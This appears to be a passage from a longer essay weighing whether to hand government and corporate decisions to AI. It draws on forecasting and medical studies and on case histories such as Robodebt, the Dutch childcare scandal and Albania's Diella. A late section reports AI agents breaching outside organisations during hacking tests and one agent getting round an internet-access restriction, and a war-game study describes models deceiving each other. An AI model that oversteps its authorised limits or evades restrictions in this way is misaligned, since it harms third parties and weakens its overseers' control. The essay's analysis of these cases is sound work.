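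In October 2025 the best human forecasters were still more accurate than AI. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a survey of earlier analyses, gives a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in previous tournaments, and 0.101 for the AI model GPT-4.5. In February 2026 the forecasting website Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

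The gap between bots and professional forecasters has narrowed quickly. In a test that ran from January to April 2026, Metaculus compared the combined forecasts of ten professionals with those of a team of leading bots on 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The bots' average score against the professionals was −1.25, where zero means a tie, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Their score in the previous test, in the second quarter of 2025, was −20.03. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often had larger margins on the questions they won. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still outscored every bot.

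By July, several AI systems' scores on ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. The comparison in the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* has a weakness in that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. On 5 September, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

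Winning the Cup doesn't prove that AI is better than the best humans, who may not have entered. Most human entrants also answer few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that one of Metaculus's own bots came 23rd of 539 entrants in the autumn 2025 Cup, but also 23rd of the 42 who had forecast on most questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. Its author, who works with an AI forecasting company, thought a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best humans, and now thinks the two are close. AI may still have worse judgement, but it can often use research instead, for instance by reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

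AI is probably about as accurate as very good human forecasters on questions that will be resolved within a few months, and it is far cheaper. Superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 and take a week, while Hindustan Times reports that one company's AI forecast takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. A government office that could never afford superforecasters might reasonably use AI for hundreds of routine forecasts.

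### Doctors and managers

In medicine, AI has done very well on written cases. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) asked 50 doctors to diagnose such cases and gave half of the doctors access to GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the unaided doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), by Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, tested a system on 304 difficult cases from a medical journal, in which it had to ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis. The system was right about 80% of the time, compared with 20% for 21 experienced doctors.

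That comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage, because they had to work without colleagues, reference books or internet searches. Journals also publish unusual cases, whereas a family doctor mostly has to work out which of many tired patients are ill. Real patients also have to describe their illness. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain. AI models working alone named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but people who used the same models to decide what to do named one less than 35% of the time, no better than people without them. They often left out details the AI needed or missed the right suggestion in its reply.

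Management has few tests of this kind, because a business decision may take years to succeed or fail. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, shortened the wait by using 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter. They asked AI models to compare every pair of projects and predict which would raise more. They gave the same task to 346 managers, and three investors with business degrees ranked all 30 projects.

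The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put about 79% of the pairs in the right order, compared with about 60% for the best human. The correlation between predicted and actual ranking was 0.74 for that model and between 0.04 and 0.45 for the humans. With only 30 projects, the model's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.87, and picking the best of many models after seeing the results slightly inflates its score. But several other models also exceeded 0.60, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

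The result is about choosing between projects other people had designed. Csaszar and colleagues recall that in 1943 Alan Turing told a colleague he wanted to build only "a mediocre brain", like the AT&T president's, that could advise whether to buy or sell. Their best model comes close to that when judging Kickstarter projects. A company president also has to come up with projects, persuade people to work on them and deal with the ones that fail.

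### Why people and machines often do worse together

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually beat the people but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations on average. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and 0.2 is usually considered a small difference.) Adding the AI improved on the people's results by 0.46 standard deviations when the people were better than the AI, but adding people lowered the AI's results by 0.54 when the AI was better.

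*Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which volunteers sorted 100 photographs into categories such as breeds of dog, and some could pass any photograph to an AI. Volunteers working alone were right 72% of the time, and the AI was right 77% of the time. Volunteers who could delegate reached 74%, which wasn't reliably better than working alone. They would have easily beaten the AI if they had passed on the photographs they were going to get wrong, but they didn't know which ones those were. They delegated sensibly on easy photographs but almost at random on hard ones, because many of the hard ones looked easy to them.

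Telling volunteers after each photograph whether they had been right made no difference. Advising them to delegate whenever they weren't certain raised the share they passed on from 13% to 34%, but their accuracy only matched the AI's. Fügener and colleagues calculated that accuracy would be highest, at 87%, if the roles were reversed, with the AI keeping the photographs it was confident about and passing the rest to a person. In that calculation, only 3 of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone.

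The MASAI trial in Sweden, led by Kristina Lång, tested a similar arrangement in breast cancer screening and included more than 105,000 women. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the trial, an AI sent most scans to one radiologist and only the riskiest to two. Radiologists found more cancers than under the usual method, with 44% less reading. By 2026 the researchers had also reported that no more cancers appeared between screenings than under the usual method. Radiologists still made every diagnosis, but the AI determined how many of them read each scan. This is a narrower power than making the diagnosis, though the power to decide how closely people review each case would be considerable in a court or a benefits office.

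Athey and colleagues predicted that people would stop paying attention as an AI got better. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who assessed 44 job applications with an AI's help. Those who had a good AI put in less effort and chose less accurately than those who knew theirs was poorer. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business problems to 758 management consultants. AI made them faster and better at most tasks. On one problem designed to mislead the AI, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly, even though they had the information they needed.

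These results weaken the case for a human veto, which works only if the person can tell when the AI is wrong. They don't show that a veto is useless, because most of the experiments lasted about an hour and used people who had never worked with the system before. A hospital could also check whether its doctors overrule an AI in the right cases, as it can check the AI itself, and drop the veto for decisions where their overrides make outcomes worse.

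### Letting the machine take the blame

People may also delegate because they don't want to make a choice. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave 5,639 participants in two studies a real choice between two charity donations, one buying a mosquito net for one child and the other buying vitamin supplements for seven. Participants could choose or hand the choice over, some to an AI and others to another participant. In the first study, 17% handed it to the AI and 6.75% to a person. In the second, with broader samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%.

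Earlier surveys had found that people dislike the idea of machines making moral decisions. They may feel differently when they have to make the decision themselves, and Hüholt and Szech think this is partly because delegating shifts responsibility. Most people kept the decision in every version, but more delegated to the AI when the donation was real (29.7%) than when it was hypothetical (25.9%), while delegation to humans fell. Participants who could hand a real choice to an AI also rated its moral abilities slightly higher, perhaps to justify delegating. But when people in the first study explained their choice, 44% of those who had used the AI said it would decide better, and only 19% mentioned responsibility. These answers are consistent with both self-deception and sincere belief.

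Delegation can also make cheating easier. Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Only 12 to 16% remained honest when they could delegate the reporting to a machine by setting a dial between accuracy and profit, which let them cheat without telling the machine to lie. Similarly, an official who asks an AI for "efficient" benefit decisions could get refusals she would be ashamed to write herself.

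### AI that chooses for a group

The experiments so far tested machines on questions of fact or on choices for one person, but governing also means choosing rules for people with conflicting interests. Raphael Koster and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI on this in *Human-Centred Mechanism Design with Democratic AI* (2022). Four players received unequal amounts of money and decided how much to put into a common fund, which then grew by 60%. A rule divided the fund among them. The researchers trained an AI on simulated players that imitated real ones to find the rule that would win the most votes.

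The AI's rule rewarded players for the share of their own money they contributed, so a poor player who gave nearly everything did well even if a rich player gave more. Players who contributed less than about half got almost nothing back. New groups of people preferred this rule to an equal split and to a rule that returned money in proportion to the amount each player contributed. It also won more votes than human referees trained to seek votes.

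Koster and colleagues (2025) later had an AI manage a shared pool of resources that would run out if players kept too much. It learned to give generously when the pool was full and to temporarily give less to players who had contributed little. Groups earned more and shared more equally under the AI than under simpler rules. The researchers then studied its behavior and wrote a similar rule that people could understand, which players preferred to the AI. For a tax or fishing quota, this suggests using AI to discover a good rule and then letting people adopt it as an ordinary law, which they can read and repeal. In both experiments, though, the researchers chose the AI's goal, players had little to lose, and there were no political parties, lobbyists or old grievances.

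An AI can also help a group agree without making decisions for it. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) built the "Habermas Machine", named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it with 5,734 people in Britain. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them and put forward the one with the broadest predicted support. Members criticised the statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. That lead is modest, and the human mediators were other participants without professional training. The groups also only had to agree on a statement, which is much easier than agreeing on who should pay for a policy.

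Machines could also help groups keep promises. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (2024) summarises a mathematical model in which players lose everything unless they contribute enough over several rounds. Groups avoided disaster more often when each player committed an artificial agent to a strategy in advance than when players chose each round and sometimes made mistakes. This was true even if some players had picked the wrong agent, though groups using agents didn't always contribute more in total. The model has many agents with separate owners, so it doesn't particularly support rule by a single AI.

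Language models have looked much less reassuring in simulated crises. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models by having copies of each govern eight imaginary countries. All five models escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave one fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The two groups broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario affected them strongly.

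Newer models reason better but are not necessarily more restrained. Kenneth Payne (2026) set three of them against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. They tried to deceive each other and wrote long, sophisticated analyses of their opponents' intentions. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model chose to surrender. Payne had no human players for comparison, and a model may treat such a game as fiction in which nobody dies. People also behave more recklessly in war games than they would if they held office. Still, the experiments provide no evidence that better reasoning produces restraint.

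### How often an AI finishes the job

A crisis may take weeks to manage, and most experiments last minutes. METR, a non-profit group that tests AI systems, measures how long a job AI can handle. Its researchers time people on a set of mostly software tasks, give the same tasks to an AI and fit a curve to its successes. As Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, explains, the best-known number is the length of task at which the curve crosses 50%. If that length is h, the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is roughly

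1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

For GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, h (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) was 2 hours 17 minutes on the tasks METR then used. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites METR's report for a length of only 25 minutes at 80% success. These two points give a k, the steepness of the curve, of about 0.8, and the curve can then be used to estimate rough task lengths for higher success rates.

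| Chance of success | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 95% | about 4 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds |

The 95% and 99% rows extrapolate the curve beyond what METR published and may be quite inaccurate. But they show why Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% standard doesn't address reliability at all. A programmer who can test the results may be happy with 50%, because five independent attempts would give her a 97% chance of at least one that works, and she could discard the rest. Ministers can't choose a pension reform by trying five and keeping the best.

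The horizons have grown very fast since then. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The margin of error runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a news report that recent models can complete tasks that take about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, an 80% horizon one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon would reach today's 50% figure in less than nine months.

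AI agents succeed less often on real work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The task length at which agents succeed half the time is therefore a few hours at most, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. He is right that the chart doesn't measure performance on ordinary work. But doubling the success rate in seven months is fairly fast, and a company's internal tasks may get harder as staff learn to give their agents more ambitious ones.

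How well AI performs depends on the kind of task as much as its length. OpenAI found that its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% of the time at launching them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Developers can train a model on code by automatically rewarding programs that run, but they can't automatically check whether a research question was worth asking. A government would have the same difficulty with many of its decisions.

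### Contested goals, rare disasters and long horizons

Every accuracy score requires a standard for what counts as correct. Two judges could accept the same prediction for every defendant in New York and still disagree about how many people to jail to prevent one missed court date, and a larger sample would not settle their disagreement. Koster and colleagues used votes as the standard, which is a respectable choice, but a majority can vote to take a minority's money.

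Some supporters of handing decisions to AI hope it will also become better at deciding what to value. Bentham's Bulldog made skill in moral philosophy one of his conditions for a general transfer of power. METR's new tasks included scoring philosophical arguments, and models did worse than humans at this, according to Newsroom America. Models may soon catch up, but a high score would show only that they agreed with the people who set the standard, and those people might be wrong.

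Measuring the risk of a rare disaster takes many trials. Suppose a government would let an AI manage military crises only if it caused a catastrophe in fewer than 1 in 500. To be 95% confident of that, testers would need about 1,500 independent crises without a catastrophe. There haven't been that many real crises, and simulated ones help only if the AI would act the same way with real missiles. Human leaders have also faced too few nuclear crises to show whether the world has survived them through skill or luck.

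The forecasting results are also narrower than a government needs. A minister deciding whether to raise a tax needs to know what would happen if she did, but tournament questions are mostly about what will happen. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he consulted thought AI had improved but was still behind superforecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead, because the condition may predict an outcome without causing it. For example, a party may be more likely to win an election during a recession, so its victory would predict a weak economy.

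Researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, to test whether AI can tell causes from coincidences. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows, which no one can do with a country. Alexander thinks the gap between ordinary and causal forecasts may be similar in the game and in the world. It might be, but investors and voters, unlike Freeciv players, read the forecasts and change their plans in response.

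No test of AI forecasters has yet run for decades. The Metaculus Cup covers four months. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge on forecasts several years ahead, though AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check. Astral Codex Ten suggests removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI and asking it to forecast them. For example, an AI that knew nothing after 1950 could try to predict the next fifty years, and researchers could check its answers immediately. But because people governed during those decades, this wouldn't test whether an AI could foresee the effects of its own rule, as a permanent AI ruler would have to.

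## What happened when governments and companies handed decisions to computers

Most experiments can be scored because somebody knows the right answers. A government that automates a decision usually has no such answers to check against, and the first people to notice a mistake are often the ones it harms. How long it takes them to get the mistake corrected matters as much as how often the computer is wrong.

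### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used a computer system, now known as Robodebt, to claim money back from people who had received welfare benefits. Recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefits fell as their earnings rose. The tax office usually had only a total for the year from each employer. Robodebt spread this total evenly over the fortnights the employer had listed, often the whole year, and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the person had reported less, the system treated the difference as a sign of overpayment, and the person had to prove otherwise.

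Suppose a woman is out of work for the first half of the year, reports no earnings and receives benefits. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Her $26,000 in earnings for the year averages $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $1,000 every fortnight while she was unemployed. She gets a bill even though she reported everything correctly. Averaging works when earnings are steady, which they seldom are for people who move on and off benefits.

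Before Robodebt, staff investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year, often by asking the employer for payroll records. At its peak, the new system started about 20,000 cases a week. It could do this because the government had moved the slow part of the work to the recipients, who had to find payslips that were sometimes more than five years old.

When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

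Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be lawful. Many people complained at the end of 2016. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that an average didn't prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the system, and because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, few other people learned that they could win. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, days before it conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, a former student. Refunds began in 2020, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

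Robodebt is weak evidence about whether a capable AI would decide well, because it did arithmetic that anyone could do on a spreadsheet and did worse than the staff it replaced. It is better evidence about the power to take a decision back. Ministers could have switched the system off at any time, so they had delegated decisions, not handed them over permanently. But they had counted on the savings, and a royal commission found in 2023 that officials had kept the legal problem hidden.

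### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands the computer had less authority. The tax administration paid parents part of the cost of childcare, and from 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications by their risk of containing errors. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that nationality was one of the model's inputs, so applicants could get a higher score because they weren't Dutch citizens. The official who received an application wasn't told why it had scored high.

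Under a rule that people had made, the administration then took back the whole benefit if a parent couldn't show she had paid her full share of the childcare bill. For example, a parent with a €10,000 bill might receive €8,000 and owe the other €2,000 herself. If she paid only €1,800, she had to return all €8,000. The administration also cut off whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency, because it assumed that 80% of them were cheating.

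Many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. About 70,000 parents later applied for compensation, and the government has recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims.

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer in Eindhoven, began fighting for parents at one agency in 2014. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in August 2017 and recommended compensation, but the highest Dutch administrative court kept upholding the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and a few members of parliament kept pressing for documents. A parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. Officials were still settling claims in 2025.

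*AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026), a policy paper on how governments should adopt such tools, treats the Dutch experience as partly encouraging because public bodies could find out how the system had reached its results, explain the discrimination to the public and remove the system. A model that nobody could inspect would have been worse. But the explanation came years late, and only after outsiders forced it.

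In the Swedish breast-screening trial, an AI also chose which cases people would examine more closely, but the closer look helped the patient, while in the Netherlands it could bankrupt a family. The penalty in Dutch law was so harsh that even a perfectly accurate model would have ruined parents who made small mistakes. With a fairer penalty, the biased model would have caused innocent parents some paperwork and worry, which is still unjust but far easier to put right. The case also doesn't show that people would have been kinder without the computer, since officials and judges applied the harshest rule themselves.

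### Albania's AI minister

On 11 September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would become minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Diella would assess every bid and help make public tenders "100% free of corruption", according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). Firstpost reported that ministries would gradually hand over the awarding of tenders to Diella. A week later the opposition banged on tables in parliament and boycotted the vote, and the cabinet's programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber. The session lasted 25 minutes, according to Fortune (2025).

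Diella's job is much more modest in practice. It helps people use e-Albania, the government's website for public services. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) gives the government's own count of 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents. The National Agency for Information Society, which runs the state's computer systems, built Diella as a chatbot with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* (Pérez, 2026) describes its later promotion to ministerial rank. An expert quoted in ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) called Diella a standard electronic service with a face and a name.

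Diella doesn't appear to have chosen the winner of any tender. In September 2026 the head of the procurement agency told journalists that the project was still in development, Pérez reports. That same month, the authorities cancelled a $45 million tender for kidney dialysis over errors in the documents, after the publicly owned company running it had declared the only bidder the winner, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania Cancels $45 Million Hemodialysis Tender After Sole Bidder Was Declared Winner* (2026).

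On 17 November 2026 Rama said the government was ready to start building a new procurement system. Diella would collect each company's records from more than 40 public registers, so firms would no longer have to do it themselves. It would also help write specifications, set price limits and evaluate bids. But people would still make the decisions, according to the government's account in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Brojka expected the state to buy a different AI system for procurement anyway. So after fourteen months as a minister, Diella only gives advice, and it has given little on tenders so far.

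It took over a year to settle who is responsible for Diella, and the answer is still incomplete. The president's decrees made Rama responsible for setting it up and running it. Thirty-nine opposition members asked the Constitutional Court to strike down those passages, and on 8 October 2026 the court refused. According to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), the court reasoned that Diella is a platform with no legal personality and that nobody had appointed it to the cabinet. The court also held that technology can't create or transfer public power, and that the official who holds a power by law remains answerable for using it, with or without AI. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court also wanted a clear legal basis for public uses of AI, human oversight, and a way to suspend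 a system if someone may have tampered with its data.

The court didn't rule on the merits, because it found that the decrees set no general rule and that the members lacked standing. Two judges dissented, arguing that a minister has to be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility, so presenting software as one breaks the law and can't be excused as image-making. The majority's principle is clear enough but may be hard to apply. Albania changed its procurement law in 2024 to allow AI at several stages, from drafting tender documents to monitoring contracts, but Brojka found nothing in the changes about which institution is liable when a system goes wrong.

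The agency that built Diella is under investigation. Prosecutors accuse its director and deputy director of breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, and the authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. No court has convicted anyone, and Diella's own development is not among the suspect tenders, according to bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*. 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, which summarises an investigation by the journalists' network of that name, reports that a technology entrepreneur said kidnappers had threatened to kill him unless he withdrew complaints about more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. Even if an AI scored every bid fairly, it could not stop competitors from being frightened away.

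Using AI to award tenders might even help to hide corruption. Kayser-Bril points out in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that officials who rig a tender by hand risk exposure, whereas someone who altered the code or training data of a system nobody could audit might leave no trace. Brojka adds that a model trained on past awards could learn to prefer the companies that won them through bribery. She also describes a less ambitious use in Brazil, where the federal comptroller's office built a system called Alice to detect possible fraud in tenders.

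Rama said that procurement procedures without competition had fallen from 31% of the total in 2012 to 2.4% last year. If that is right, nearly all of the fall came from ordinary reforms, since Diella wasn't awarding contracts, which suggests that procurement can improve without an AI minister. Diella has so far made no decision that can be judged. Albania does show that a leader can gain from seeming to delegate while keeping all the power.

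### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Companies can lose control of an automated decision much faster than governments do. Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, began using new trading software on 1 August 2012 but had failed to install it on one of its eight servers. That server still held old code, which the new orders activated. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight's computers made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

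According to a 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the company hadn't designed them as alarms and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, engineers guessed that the new software was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made the losses worse. Staff could stop the system at any time, but they had to work out what was wrong while it lost about $10 million a minute. This is a small example of the problem with human vetoes over very fast systems.

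Still, Knight's mistake lasted less than an hour and Australia's lasted years, partly because an organisation corrects a machine quickly when it loses money from the mistake. Knight was losing its own money, whereas Robodebt's errors brought the government money from people who were scattered and mostly poor.

### Kidney exchange

Many people with kidney failure have a relative or friend who would give them a kidney but isn't a match because of blood group or tissue type. Two such patients can sometimes swap donors. In *Kidney Exchange* (2004), Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver worked out how to organise these swaps on a large scale.

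Choosing which swaps to make is hard because each pair can take part in only one. For example, if there are four pairs, pair 1 might be able to swap with pair 2, pair 2 with pair 3, and pair 3 with pair 4. A coordinator who starts by matching pairs 2 and 3 gets kidneys for only two patients, while matching 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 gets kidneys for all four. With hundreds of pairs, and swaps that can also involve three pairs in a circle, nobody could find the best combination by hand.

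A computer can, by solving the following problem:

maximise Σ w(c) · x(c)

Here c is a possible swap, and x(c) is 1 if the programme carries it out and 0 if it doesn't. The weight w(c) is the number of transplants in the swap, adjusted for priorities such as helping patients who are especially hard to match. No pair may appear in more than one chosen swap. Programmes usually keep each circle short because the operations should happen at about the same time. Otherwise a donor could back out once her own patient had a kidney, and no law would make her go ahead. A donor who comes forward without a patient can start a longer chain, because each pair's patient receives a kidney before the pair's donor gives one. David Abraham, Avrim Blum and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2007 that a computer could find the best set of swaps among 10,000 pairs.

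American hospitals now carry out more than a thousand of these transplants a year. Stuart Flechner and colleagues (2018) compared 2,037 recipients from the largest US programme with other recipients of kidneys from living donors. The transplanted kidneys lasted about as long in both groups, even though the programme's recipients were much harder to match. Nearly 23% of them had antibodies against most potential donors, compared with about 4% of the others.

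The programmes had problems at first. John Dickerson and colleagues (2013) found that only about 7% of the matches proposed in one national US programme led to a transplant. Laboratory tests showed that some patients would reject the kidney, hospitals turned down some donors, and some patients became too ill. A failed match usually causes only a delay, because the computer just proposes matches and doctors test the patient's blood against the donor's before anyone operates. A 93% failure rate would be intolerable in a system that could order operations. Researchers could also use the record of failures to improve the matching, for instance by favouring swaps more likely to pass the tests.

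It also helps that almost everyone agrees on the goal, which is more successful transplants. Doctors and patients' representatives can argue openly about priorities, such as how much extra weight to give a child, and then write the answer into the formula. Patients and donors can refuse any match. Most swaps would never happen if the computer didn't find them, so even a mediocre program is better than none.

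Kidney exchange offers some support for having one coordinator. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues concluded in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (2019) that the American system was losing transplants because it was fragmented. Hospitals matched their easiest pairs internally and sent the difficult ones to the national programmes. Fixing this and related problems could raise the number of transplants by 30 to 63%. A larger pool contains more possible swaps, so one programme can do better than many. In this case, though, all the members want the same thing and any of them can leave.

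### AI companies and their own agents

The companies that build AI have gone further than most in giving it their own work. Anthropic says that Claude, its AI model, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work. The figure relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so a bias toward AI would inflate it, though an equally strong bias in both months couldn't explain most of the rise. Claude may also have made much less than a quarter of the important decisions, since it could lead a hundred small experiments while a few people decided what kind of model to build next. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities.

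In 2026 both companies also found that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had exceeded their authority. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test took part in the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the breach three days after it ended, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

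On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. In September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Both sets of breaches happened in hacking tests, where the task was to break into something, so they are a poor guide to how often an agent that handles invoices would overstep. But the breached organisations were real, and the developers were slow to see what their systems were doing. The Hugging Face case also bears on whether many AIs would keep one another in check, because hundreds of agents stayed out of the attack without preventing it.

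The developers had assessed some of these risks beforehand. In an October 2025 report, Anthropic judged that there was a very low, but not negligible, risk that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on its own aims. The later breaches don't contradict that judgment, because they involved newer models and fell far short of a catastrophe. OpenAI said in August that it couldn't rule out the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework for GPT-6 Astra, its leading model. On 1 September it placed the model at that level and restricted its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

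OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after an agent got round a restriction on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause training and most other use of its most capable models until it had more safeguards. These corrections took weeks, far less time than Australia or the Netherlands needed. However, each company decided when it was safe to resume work on models it profits from. Both have promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which would help if the evaluators can publish their findings.

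### Why the record looks worse, or better, than it is

These cases don't show how often automation fails, because courts, journalists and royal commissions investigate failures and rarely examine a system that pays the right pension every month. Suppose governments run 1,000 automated systems and 20 fail badly. If investigators write reports on all 20 and researchers write up 5 of the 980 that work, 80% of the reports will describe failures, even though only 2% of the systems failed.

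In November, Rama defended Albanian procurement by comparing it to surgery. One unsuccessful operation becomes a public drama, he said in remarks published by the Media and Information Agency, while 60,000 successful ones a year make no news. He is right that failures get more coverage than successes. But a hospital's failure rate can at least be calculated from its total number of operations, and a minister who chooses his own statistics is being selective, just as the news is.

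Failures can also stay hidden. For its first year or so, Robodebt looked like a success in the government's accounts because many people who couldn't find old payslips or were afraid to argue paid money they didn't owe. Private suppliers may have good reason not to look for failures in their products. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a program that hundreds of American hospitals were already using to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They checked it against the records of 27,697 patients in Michigan and found that it missed 67% of those who developed sepsis, performing much worse than its developer had reported.

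A similar sepsis tool did better in a study of five hospitals by Roy Adams and colleagues (2022), which found that fewer patients died when a clinician confirmed the tool's warning within three hours. The clinicians were not assigned at random, so the quick ones may simply have been better. Together, the two studies suggest that sepsis tools vary in how well they work, and that a hospital has to test the one it is buying on its own patients.

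Kidney exchange is as unusual as Robodebt. Researchers write about it because it works, and because Roth shared a Nobel prize in 2012 partly for designing it. Systems chosen before anyone knew how they had turned out would give a fairer picture. The Netherlands Court of Audit came close to this in 2022, when it examined nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies used in decisions affecting citizens or businesses. Six failed at least one of its basic requirements, which covered matters such as privacy, bias and accountability. But nine is a small sample, and an algorithm can fail a requirement without harming anyone.

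## The argument for one coordinating AI and the argument for many

Robodebt harmed hundreds of thousands of people, but only in Australia. Other governments could read about it and avoid copying it. If one AI coordinated the whole world, a similar mistake would reach everybody, and no outside country could offer an example or a refuge. People who want a single coordinator therefore have to show that a world of separate powers is even more dangerous.

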